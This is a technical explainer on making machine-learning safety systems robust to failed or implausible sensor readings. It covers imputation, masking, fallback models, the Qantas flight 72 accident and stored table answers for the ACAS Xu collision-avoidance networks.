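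Ferreira and colleagues explain in their survey that input checks don't account for a model's particular weaknesses because the checks are independent of the model. The survey recommends them where the operating domain is clearly defined and the model reliably makes no errors within it, but few perception models are that reliable.

Using the model's own features doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether feature distance could pick out dogs. Ranking by feature distance rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the two looked alike in its features. Li and colleagues conclude that small changes cannot repair such methods. Their conclusion is about novelty detection,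 which a drone doesn't need if its dangerous region is known to begin at 0 °C.

### Why a zero is not an absence

After a check finds a bad reading, the system has to replace it. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) points out that the software must still supply a value for a failed sensor. A model trained without missing inputs treats that value as a measurement.

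*A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) simulates dead road sensors by replacing their readings with zero. The software then scales every reading by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the readings are speeds, with an average of 60 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 15. The zero enters the model as −4, which represents stopped traffic. If an engineer inserts the zero after scaling instead, it represents traffic moving at 60 miles an hour, so both methods encode missing data as a speed.

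Sometimes the placeholder for a missing input already has a meaning in the data. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compares several ways of filling lost readings about surrounding vehicles. One inserts the data set's default value for "no neighbouring vehicle", so the model cannot distinguish a lost reading from an empty lane. In fusion research, real zeros can similarly be confused with inserted ones, so *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) relies on a separate record of which zeros the experimenters inserted.

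Blanked-out image regions mislead models too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which convolutional networks, a common type of image model, chose the wrong class when any small part of the picture was masked. In another example, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, a flatworm image with scattered patches missing was classified as a crossword puzzle. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that removing random square patches reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first, so the pattern of holes did more damage than the loss of content.

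### Teaching the model about gaps

Blanking out inputs at random during training can teach a model to work without them. *Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (2025) did this for a model that decodes behaviour from brain signals. The model's decoding became more robust to missing samples, and the benefit grew as more samples went missing.

The artificial gaps should resemble the real ones, because training only on scattered gaps gives a model no examples of a whole flight without thermometer readings. *LSM-2* (2025), a model for data from wearable devices, was trained with three patterns: scattered gaps, stretches of time with every sensor missing, and single sensors missing throughout.

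For images, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* treats this kind of training as only a partial solution. It proposes carrying the mask through the network's layers so that the model processes only the visible part of the image. Masking is simpler with vision transformers, which handle an image as a list of patches, because the software can leave hidden patches off the list.

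Another remedy is a missing-value flag, an extra input for each sensor. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) defines it as 1 if the sensor was observed and 0 if it was missing. The flag lets a model distinguish a true zero from a placeholder, but only if the training data contain missing values, because a model trained only on flags of 1 has not learned what a 0 means.

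In data like the diabetes records, a gap may mean that a patient was too ill to attend, so a model can also learn to predict illness from the flag. This helps until the clinic changes how it keeps records and a gap comes to mean something else.

Some statistical models need no placeholder for a missing reading. The Gaussian mixture model in the lane-change study, for example, can average over all the values the reading might have had. This requires no assumption about how sensors fail, but most neural networks cannot do this calculation.

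Flags and averaging both work only if something else has detected the failure. A thermometer stuck at 12 °C sets no flag, so the model keeps using that reading.

### Switching to a model without the missing inputs

Engineers can train several models instead of training one to handle missing inputs. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Trustly, a payments company that assesses fraud risk with data from customers' banks. When a bank's service fails, a group of features becomes unavailable, and the system switches to a model trained without that group.

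Two further steps handle failures of the model service. If the main model responds too slowly, the system may retry it. With a limit of 300 milliseconds and a wait of 100 milliseconds per attempt, the first attempt and two retries use all the available time, leaving none for a fallback unless it has been running in parallel. If every other model is unavailable, a small model built into the main application makes the decision.

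Using a fallback lowers performance. On a standard measure that combines how many frauds a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct, the largest gap between the main model and a fallback was about 9 percent. The gap for the small built-in model was about 58 percent, but less than 0.00001 percent of payments reached that model.

The number of models can also grow quickly with the number of feature groups. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum for *N* groups as *N*! (*N* factorial). This matches their example, where three groups give 6 models, but the general formula should be 2ᴺ − 2, the number of ways to lose at least one group and keep at least one. Ten groups would need 1,022 models, which is still far too many to maintain. The paper recommends dropping any model that does no better than one using fewer groups.

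Polleti and colleagues argue that separate models are more predictable, because engineers can measure each one's performance before a failure happens. This is only partly an advantage over training a single model with random gaps, since testers can blank out the same features and measure that model too. The stronger argument for a separate model is that the corrupted value cannot reach it. For a system with a handful of sensors, such as the drone, separate models are probably easier to defend to a safety assessor. With dozens of sensors that fail in many combinations, training one model on realistic gaps becomes more practical.

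### What losing a sensor did to a wearable system

*Uncertainty-Guided Counterfactual Sensor Selection and Safety-Gated Recognition for Autonomous Sensing Agents* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a model trained on complete data loses a sensor. The model recognises seven activities of warehouse workers, such as walking or pushing a cart, from motion sensors on the left side, right side and trunk of the body. It classifies two seconds of data at a time. To simulate a lost sensor, the researchers set all nine of its channels to zero.

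They scored the model by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all activities, so rare activities count as much as common ones. An activity's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that activity that are correct.

| Simulated fault | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.696 |
| Left sensor lost | 0.492 |
| Trunk sensor lost | 0.365 |
| Right sensor lost | 0.435 |
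| A fifth of the trunk sensor's samples lost | 0.586 |
| Strong noise | 0.506 |
| Right sensor delayed by 0.1 seconds | 0.665 |

Replacing the trunk sensor's readings with zeros cut the score by nearly half. Part of that drop comes from the missing information and part from the zeros themselves. An accelerometer at rest still measures gravity, so zero on all three axes means free fall. The model wasn't retrained without each sensor, so the results don't show how much of the drop better masking would have avoided.

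Guo and colleagues then added a safety gate that can accept the model's label, request one sensor's data again, or hand the case to a fallback. The gate estimates the probability that the label is wrong from the model's confidence and a quality score for each sensor, then picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0.30 for a handoff, and 0.10 for a request plus the risk expected to remain afterwards. When a request wouldn't help, the gate accepts any label with an estimated risk below 30 percent. A system in which errors injure people would need a far lower limit and would hand off more often.

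Across seven simulated faults, the gate reduced unsafe acceptance, the share of accepted labels that were wrong, from 33.0 to 13.8 percent. It did so by accepting only about a third of the cases, handing 57.5 percent to the fallback and requesting new sensor data for the other 8.9 percent. The gate therefore accepted about 5 wrong labels per 100 cases, compared with 33 when the system accepted everything.

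A simpler gate that used only the model's confidence reached 14.7 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which sensor had failed. A gate that used only sensor quality reached 26.6 percent. The averages also hide a dangerous failure when workers were standing still. The full gate held back 84 percent of those cases, but the labels it accepted in the rest were all wrong.

The results are probably better than a real system would achieve. The gate received ratings of each sensor's data quality from the simulation, whereas a real gate would have to get them from checks like those above. The researchers also used the same kinds of fault to build and test the gate, and the test data came from only two people.

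### When to mask

Masking one source is right when that source is corrupt and the others are enough for the decision. If the drone's pressure sensor fails, temperature and humidity still show whether ice is likely, and a model trained to work without pressure readings can continue. When the other sources are not enough, the system can instead fill the gap with an estimate, such as a reading from a second sensor.

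Engineers have to test whether the remaining inputs suffice inside the hazardous data region, because overall accuracy can hide failures there. Suppose 5 percent of planned flights pass through freezing air, and a model without a temperature reading wrongly calls all of those safe but judges every other flight correctly. The model is still right 95 percent of the time, so engineers who look only at overall accuracy could conclude that it barely needs the temperature reading.

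Masking is dangerous when the masked input is the one that reveals the hazard. Suppose an out-of-distribution check flags a temperature reading that correctly indicates frost. Rejecting the whole input keeps the drone on the ground, but masking the temperature or replacing it with a typical value hides the frost from the model.

The system should therefore mask a sensor only when there is evidence that the sensor is at fault, such as an impossible jump or disagreement with two others, and not just because a value is unusual. Even if the drone's temperature sensor is proven faulty, the model should not continue without a temperature reading. If no other thermometer is available before launch, the system should reject the whole input and leave the decision to a function that does not assume the air is warm.

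## Replacing missing or implausible values

Common methods of value replacement can supply very different values for the same gap.

Suppose the drone climbs at 5 metres a second and its thermometer reports every 30 seconds. The air cools by about 1 °C between reports, so the true temperatures are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 °C. After the third report the thermometer fails and returns 60 °C each time. The input check rejects 60 as impossible, so the software must supply substitutes for the last three readings. In the table, x is the rejected reading and x̂ is the substitute. The training mean and the results for neighbours and trees are invented for illustration.

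| Substitute | Formula | Values supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping to a limit | x̂ = min(max(x, a), b), with limits a = −30 and b = 45 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Last good value | x̂ = the most recent reading that passed the checks | 1, 1, 1 |
| Training mean | x̂ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n, over all n training readings | 12, 12, 12 |
| Nearest neighbours | x̂ = average temperature of the k training flights whose other readings are closest | 2, 1, 1 |
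| Bagged trees | x̂ = (T₁(z) + … + T_B(z)) / B, where z is the other readings and each T is a decision tree | 1, 1, 0 |
| Virtual sensor | x̂ = 3 − 0.0065h, where h is the height above the launch pad in metres | 0.1, −0.9, −1.9 |

Clamping assumes that the true value lies close to the limit. This is reasonable for a humidity sensor that shows 102 percent in fog, because the software can reduce the reading to 100. With a broken thermometer, clamping replaces an obviously wrong reading with a plausible upper limit, such as 45 °C, which later range checks will accept. Clamping also does nothing for a missing reading, because there is no number to clamp.

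Holding the last good value assumes the quantity changes little during the gap. Here the error grows from 1 to 3 degrees, and the model receives a temperature above freezing for as long as the hold lasts.

When we replace a missing value with the training mean, we assume that the value is typical. We don't use the other sensors' readings of today's weather, so the errors here are 12, 13 and 14 degrees.

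Nearest neighbours and bagged trees estimate the temperature from the other readings. If the three training flights with the most similar pressure and humidity had temperatures of 4, 2 and 0 °C, the nearest-neighbour estimate is their average, 2 °C. This estimate depends on how the software scales the readings, because differences in pressure measured in pascals would otherwise outweigh differences in humidity measured in percent. A decision tree sorts the training flights with yes-or-no questions, such as whether humidity is above 80 percent, and returns the average temperature of the flights whose answers match those for the current flight. Bagging trains many trees, each on a random sample of the training flights, and averages their estimates, so the result is steadier than a single tree's.

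Both methods need training flights that resemble the current one. Few of the drone's training flights were in freezing air, so the neighbours of a freezing flight are mostly warmer flights. A tree cannot return a temperature below the coldest in its training data, and averaging pulls the rare cold values towards the common ones.

A virtual sensor calculates the missing value from other signals, using either a physical law or a learned model. The drone's virtual sensor estimates temperature from the barometer's height reading and the usual rate at which air cools with height. It fails if the barometer fails or if the drone crosses a weather front into colder air. In this example, it is the only method that gives a temperature below freezing.

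### Filling gaps in fusion data

*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* compares simple substitutes for corrupt sensor readings on data from a tokamak, a fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. A sudden loss of confinement, called a disruption, releases the plasma's energy into the walls within milliseconds. The models, trained on undamaged data, use 150 milliseconds of data from 18 signals to predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later. The tests set some readings to zero and either left the zeros in place or replaced them with the training mean or the last good value. The replacement step used the exact locations of the corrupt readings, so the results assume perfect fault detection.

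One of the models was a recurrent network, which processes readings in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. When half of all readings became zeros at random, its error rose by 57 percent. Replacing each zero with the last good value removed almost all of that increase. Because the gaps were scattered, the last good reading was usually less than a millisecond old.

Zeros at the end of the 150 milliseconds did far more damage, raising the network's error by 212 percent, to 1.55 on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. Holding the last value limited the increase to 1.7 percent when the final 15 milliseconds were missing and to 15 percent when the final 30 were missing, but helped little with longer gaps. Filling in the training mean made the error worse, at 1.88, when the final 75 milliseconds were missing.

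The study also tested an alarm that sounds when the predicted current falls below a set fraction of its average for that run. The true positive rate is the share of disruptions for which the alarm sounded beforehand. These are the rates for three models, on undamaged data and with the last quarter of each input corrupted.

| Model | Undamaged data | Zeros left in | Training mean | Last good value |
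|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Convolutional network | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The recurrent network raised no alarms when missing values were replaced with zeros. Replacing them with the training mean restored all the alarms, even though it made the network's predictions of the current worse. The study attributes this to the zeros hiding the fall in current. That explains why the alarms returned, but not why their rate was almost twice as high as with undamaged data. Holding the last value also did better than undamaged data in all three models.

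A detector should not improve when it loses its most recent readings, so the filled-in values probably caused many of the extra alarms. Detections also rose when the gaps were random, and the study attributes that rise to false drops in the predicted current.

All 50 test runs ended in disruption, so the study could not measure false alarms. An alarm that always sounded would also score 1.00. At JET, a large European tokamak, about 3 to 4 percent of routine runs ended in disruption. In 1,000 such runs, that alarm would catch all 30 to 40 disruptions but interrupt at least 960 healthy runs. An equally sensitive alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would interrupt about 48. The published results fit either alarm. Telling them apart would require corrupting and filling data from runs that ended normally.

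The alarm rates are also uncertain because the study chose the alarm thresholds on the same 50 runs it used for scoring and trained each model only once. Even with undamaged data, the alarms gave an average warning of only 12 to 15 milliseconds, while a safe shutdown of a large reactor needs 50 to 100.

The results for prediction error are firmer and support holding the last value across short gaps. Because the results reverse between the two measures, engineers also have to test a substitute on the output that triggers the safety action, and include healthy cases in the test.

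### Estimating a value from other signals

Unlike a held value, a virtual sensor can provide information about what happened after the real sensor failed, as long as other sensors still respond to the same event. In the final year of Alcator C-Mod, an American tokamak, the coil that measured plasma current failed. Operators calculated the current from other magnetic sensors using Ampère's law, which relates a current to the magnetic field around it. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, which relies on a personal account from the physicist Robert Granetz, the machine's disruption predictor caught as large a share of disruptions as before.

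Where no simple law connects the signals, engineers can train a model to estimate the value, but the sensors that model depends on can fail too. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested nine models on nine data sets, with tasks such as estimating heart rate from a wristband or the charge left in a battery. They corrupted one input at a time with ten kinds of fault, including drift, noise and a stuck reading, at 20 levels of severity. Every model did worse in at least one setting than a rule that always predicts the training average.

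Replacing the faulty input with its training mean did not always prevent this. On tyre temperature, the model that was most accurate with all sensors working had a typical error of 2.4. With one input replaced by its mean, the error rose to 11.2 on average across the inputs. The figures published by Brandt and colleagues imply that always guessing the average tyre temperature would have given a smaller error, about 8.3.

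Across the nine data sets, mean replacement multiplied the error of an ordinary transformer by 1.72. It multiplied the error of a second transformer, trained with randomly chosen inputs set to their mean, by only 1.03. With all sensors working, however, the second model's error was about 27 percent higher than the first model's.

If the ordinary model's error in normal operation is set to 1, it rises to 1.72 when an input is replaced, while the prepared model's error rises from 1.27 to about 1.31. On these averages, the prepared model is the better single choice only if an input is missing more than about 40 percent of the time. A system could instead run the ordinary model normally and switch to the prepared one when an input check reports a fault. This depends on the check being reliable, which Brandt and colleagues assumed for this comparison. They also did not test two sensors failing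 together, which might happen if the sensors share a power supply.

### Forecasting through an outage

A virtual sensor can also use the past of the failed sensor itself. Tomasetto, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks*, built a controller for a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. It pumps fluid in or out through the front of the cylinder to reduce the energy the flow loses, and it relies on three velocity sensors that report every 0.1 seconds. When a reading is missing, a second network estimates it:

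ŝₖ = φ(sₖ₋₁, sₖ₋₂, …; zₖ₋₁, zₖ₋₂, …)

Here ŝₖ is the estimate for step *k*, φ is the forecasting network, *s* is the earlier readings and *z* is the controller's internal states. The forecaster needs those states because the controller's actions change what the sensors would have measured. If several readings in a row are missing, the forecaster uses its earlier estimates in place of real readings.

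On test flows, the forecasts differed from the true readings by 0.19 percent on average. In one test, Tomasetto and colleagues switched off all three sensors after 3 seconds of a 5-second run, so the forecaster supplied the last 20 or so reports. In another, each sensor had up to a 50 percent chance of failing at each step. In both tests, the controller performed almost as well as it did with working sensors.

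These results look much better than those for the fusion data, probably because nothing unexpected happened during the gap. The simulated flow kept following the equations that had produced the training data. A disruption breaks the earlier pattern, so earlier readings cannot reveal it. If something had blocked the channel during the outage, the forecaster would have continued to predict a normal flow. Tomasetto and colleagues leave estimates of the forecaster's uncertainty to future work, so the controller has no measure of when the forecasts become unreliable. For now, the study supports using forecasts to bridge outages in a predictable process, but not to detect unexpected events.

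### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The flight control computers ran conventional software, with no machine learning. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the accident to false sensor data and a flaw in how the software replaced that data.

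The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when they receive a dangerously high value. Three units supplied the angle. For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units, which one false value cannot move far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. A sideways slip could make both of those sensors read wrong, and the median would then be wrong even if the sensor on the left was correct.

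If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the median, the computers held this average at its last valid value for 1.2 seconds. If a unit differed too much continuously for more than 1 second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting how far it could jump.

On flight 72, unit 1 began to send brief false spikes. Airbus later reproduced the first dive in a simulation with this sequence:

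| Time from the start of the first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second false spike | 2.3° | 26°, accepted without a check |

The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26, far above any safe angle. Two protective functions responded together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. According to the ATSB, the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling.

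Engineers added the hold after a test flight in 1991 in which two sensors on the same side were briefly wrong and the software rejected the correct third one. They required a new value after 1.2 seconds because they considered that the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old one. In their safety assessment, they concluded that the software could handle spikes from a single unit, but they did not consider two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The manufacturer of the sensor unit had not listed repeated spikes among the unit's possible failures.

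The flaw also very rarely had any effect, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it. The computers filtered out nearly all the spikes on that flight, and the ATSB knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours of A330s and A340s, which shared the software. The investigators concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by examining all types of input in each mode of the software, especially during changes between modes. They also named checks that would have prevented or weakened the dive, such as limits on each input's range or rate of change. Using the median would have worked too, since units 2 and 3 were behaving normally.

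### Limits, checks, flags and logs

A substitute needs a time limit, and engineers can derive one for a held value from how fast the quantity can change:

longest hold = safety margin / fastest possible change

If the drone's last good reading is 1 °C above freezing and the air cools by 0.0325 °C a second during a climb, the system can hold that reading for at most about 31 seconds before the air reaches freezing. At 0.1 °C above freezing, the limit is 3 seconds. A single fixed limit would have to be short enough for the worst case. A virtual sensor also needs a time limit if its errors build up, as a forecaster's can when it uses its own estimates as inputs.

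When the time runs out, the new reading has to pass every check that an ordinary reading passes. The A330's software skipped this step, partly because the aircraft could not go on using the old value and would have had no value to use if the new reading failed. Engineers need to plan for a reading that fails again. On the A330, unit 3 could have replaced unit 1. On a drone with only one thermometer, the software has to stop using the model's answer and switch to something else.

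The software should also label each substitute value with its source, its age and a validity flag, and pass these to every function that uses the value. An output check can then reject a "safe" result that relies on a temperature held too long. The flag should come from the system's own checks as well as from the sensor, because unit 1 on flight 72 marked its false angles as valid.

A log should record each rejected reading, its substitute, the reason and the duration. Replacement can work so well that nobody notices a sensor getting worse. The unit that failed on flight 72 had sent similar spikes on a flight two years earlier, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The ATSB found that the industry had limited means of tracking such faults unless someone removed the unit for examination.

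The running system can use the same log to count faults. The spikes behind the first dive each lasted less than a second, so the rule for rejecting a unit never applied to them. A limit on spikes per minute would have addressed that gap, but engineers would have to set it high enough to allow the occasional spikes that healthy units send.

### What a replacement can hide

Even a well-controlled substitute hides the fact that a reading was missing. That fact can be useful, because the hazard itself may have caused the gap. Suppose 2 percent of drone flights meet icing, and ice disables the thermometer on half of those flights. On the other flights, the thermometer fails 1 percent of the time. In 10,000 flights, 100 thermometers fail in icing and 98 fail elsewhere, so the chance of icing is about 50 percent when the thermometer has failed, compared with 2 percent overall. If the software fills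 the gap with 12 °C and passes on no flag, the model receives a mild temperature when icing is most likely.

Gaps carry such a warning more often in some systems than in others. In a tokamak, heat and electromagnetic interference can damage sensors shortly before a disruption, which would make a gap informative. But *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* examined 300 runs and found that the main gaps came at the start, when recording equipment switched on late. Expert feedback in the same study suggests that on other machines sensors more often fail after a disruption has begun, when a warning is too late. Engineers therefore have to check what happened after past sensor failures before they treat a gap as a warning.

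Replacement can also turn a true but rare value into a common one. Suppose an input check treats every temperature below −10 °C as implausible, because the training data contain none, and substitutes the training mean. Out of a million readings, 1,100 are below −10 °C, of which 1,000 are correct and 100 come from faulty thermometers. The check therefore replaces 1,000 correct readings in order to remove 100 faulty ones. A later comparison with the training data will not flag the replaced readings, because they now look typical.

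Engineers should base the limits for replacing a value on physics and the sensor's specification, not on the range of the training data. Checks for unfamiliar inputs should run on the original reading, before any replacement. A reading of −15 °C, for example, then reaches those checks unchanged, and they can prevent the model from making the decision.

### Using several substitutes at once

A single substitute value also hides its uncertainty. Suppose the drone's thermometer has failed and a virtual sensor estimates 1 °C. In past flights, the virtual sensor's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the software passes only the estimate to the model, the input doesn't show that the air could be below freezing.

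Multiple imputation replaces the missing reading with several plausible values and runs the model on each. Five random draws from the virtual sensor's distribution might be 3.1, 0.4, −1.6, 2.2 and −0.5 °C. Two of the five are below freezing. With many more draws, the share below freezing would settle at about 31 percent, which is far too high for a launch if ice could make the drone crash.

The spread of the model's predictions across the plausible values is often the most useful result. If the prediction stays the same for every value, the missing reading hardly matters. For the drone, however, agreement could mislead, because the model tends to predict "safe" in freezing air too, so all five predictions could be "safe" and two of them wrong. The software therefore also has to check whether any of the substituted values fall in the hazardous data region.

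Nearest neighbours and bagged trees already produce several estimates before averaging them, so keeping those estimates takes little extra work. But the trees' estimates understate the uncertainty, because each one is usually an average over several flights and so varies less than real temperatures do. Running the model many times also takes computing power that a small drone may not have.

Taking more draws does not correct a wrong distribution. If thermometers fail more often in cold air, records from working thermometers will make the estimates too warm, and every draw will share that error. If the average temperature in such cases is −1 °C instead of the estimated 1 °C, the chance of freezing air is 69 percent, not 31 percent. Engineers can check for this error on flights that carried a second thermometer by comparing its readings with the estimates made after the first one failed.

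## Using stored answers where the model is known to be wrong

Value replacement deals with bad inputs, but a model can also give wrong answers to good ones. If engineers can list all of those inputs in advance, they can store the correct answer for each one, and the system looks it up instead of running the model. Unlike a failover, this lookup doesn't depend on a run-time alarm, because engineers complete the list before the system enters service.

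Much of the research on this method concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the system compares its own aircraft's position, heading and speed with those of a nearby intruder and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3.

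### A table too large for the aircraft

Nobody wrote the avoidance rules by hand. As Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the designers used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score every advisory in every situation, aiming to avoid collisions with few disruptive alerts. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. If Q(s, a) is the score of advisory *a* in situation *s*, the system issues the advisory with the highest score:

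a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

The designers thinned out the table by a factor of 180, but it still covered 120 million situations with five scores each and took up more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB that could run on older certified aircraft computers. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores and stored only the network, which took up 2.4 MB. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 percent of situations. The network also ran 50 times slower than the table, so they divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories.

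In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.472. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the networks were clearly not much worse on average.

The networks disagree with the table much more often in situations that need a turn than in "clear of conflict" situations, which the average doesn't show. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the small networks with the table. Agreement ranged from 92 to 99 percent on clear situations and from 57 to 70 percent on the rest. One network agreed with the table on 97.76 percent of the clear situations but only 57.44 percent of the others. Clear situations fill large, uniform regions that a network learns easily, while the regions that need a turn are narrow and have complicated borders.

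Some of this disagreement may come from a change in the table, because the networks may have learned from an earlier version. Julian and colleagues' table had 24 million situations for each previous advisory, and the one Boniol and colleagues used has about 90 million. Julian and colleagues measured 90 to 94 percent agreement on turns for their single large network.

Many disagreements are also harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the networks can steer an aircraft into danger. They searched backwards from near collisions, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight, and usually found a failure within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already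 moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Random simulation produced only about 17 such failures in 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude. Bak and Tran did not report whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters.

### Building the store

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added a store of table entries for the regions where the networks could not be trusted. The method has five steps:

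1. Divide the input space into cells. A cell can be a single grid point of the table or a box between neighbouring points.
2. For each cell, compare the table's answers with the network's.
3. If they agree, leave the cell to the network.
4. If they disagree, or if nobody can prove that they agree, store the table's answer for that cell.
5. At run time, find the cell that contains the current input and consult the store first. Run the network only if the cell is not in the store.

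A less accurate network needs more stored answers, but the combined system still gives the table's answers. Engineers normally hold back some data to test how a model handles new cases. Here the table contains every case that matters, so the network can train on all of it, and overfitting (memorising the training data) becomes an advantage.

### A toy grid

Suppose a table covers three bearings and four distances. Each entry below gives the table's advisory followed by the network's, with the disagreements in bold.

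| Intruder's bearing | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | 4 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° to the left | right / right | **right / clear** | clear / clear | clear / clear |
| Straight ahead | right / right | right / right | right / right | clear / clear |
| 45° to the right | left / left | left / left | **clear / left** | clear / clear |

Engineers compare the network's answers with the table's at twelve points and find two disagreements. The network omits a necessary turn when the intruder is 2 km away on the left, and adds an unnecessary one when the intruder is 3 km away on the right. The engineers store the table's answers for those two points and use the network for the other ten.

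Suppose an intruder appears 2.3 km away, 40 degrees to the left. The software rounds this to 2 km and 45 degrees, finds that point in the store and returns "right". If the intruder is instead 2.6 km away, the software rounds the distance to 3 km, finds nothing in the store and runs the network on the rounded values. The network returns "clear", as the table would.

The same 12 points are also the corners of six boxes. Engineers who check boxes collect the table's answers at a box's corners, T(b), and all the answers the network can give anywhere inside the box, N(b). The network passes if

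N(b) ⊆ T(b)

which means that it never gives an answer missing from the corners. Consider the box from 1 to 2 km, between 45 degrees left and straight ahead. The table has "right" at all four corners, but the network returns "clear" at one of them, so the box goes into the store. The box from 3 to 4 km between straight ahead and 45 degrees right also fails, because the network can return "left" there and the table has no "left" at its corners. If the checking software ran out of time on another box, engineers would store that one too.

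The box from 2 to 3 km on the left passes if the network never returns "left" inside it. Its corners include both "right" and "clear", so the network may return either answer anywhere in the box. For an intruder 2.1 km away and 40 degrees to the left, the box version could therefore return "clear", while the grid version would round to the stored point and return "right".

### Checking whole boxes

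Damour and colleagues checked boxes whose edges came from the table's grid values. They began with a fast method that calculates a range wide enough to contain every output the network could produce in a box. If that range led only to permitted advisories, the network passed. Otherwise the result was "unknown", and the team turned to slower solvers such as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which had already found an input on which one of the collision-avoidance networks contradicted the table. The fast method took about 15 minutes for each network design, and the slower solvers took between 48 and 63 hours.

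This proof covered 304,000 boxes with three inputs: distance, bearing and heading. To limit the number of boxes, the team assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude and flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. They argued that decisions at lower speeds are mostly the same, but that isn't enough to extend the proof to other speeds. Allowing both speeds to vary would produce about 36.8 billion boxes. If each box took as long as before, the work would take about 660 years on the same computer instead of 48 hours, though many computers could share it.

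The proof is also looser where the table's advisory changes. In 87 percent of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, so the network must match it. In the other 13 percent, the network may give any of the advisories at the corners, as in the toy example.

### Checking every grid point

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever a network was wrong. They used two simplified open-source systems. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and has 40 networks with 53,792 points each, while VCAS gives vertical advisories and has nine networks with 4,053,465 points each. Checking a point only requires running the network once, so the method needs no solver and leaves no result unknown.

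| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share left to the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS networks are wrong on only 2.23 percent of points, but that still requires about 814,000 stored entries, which make up 99.4 percent of the system's size. The search structure uses about 280 bytes per entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a plainer format with 17 bytes per entry would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). Speed is not a problem, since an answer takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer and the system needs only one a second.

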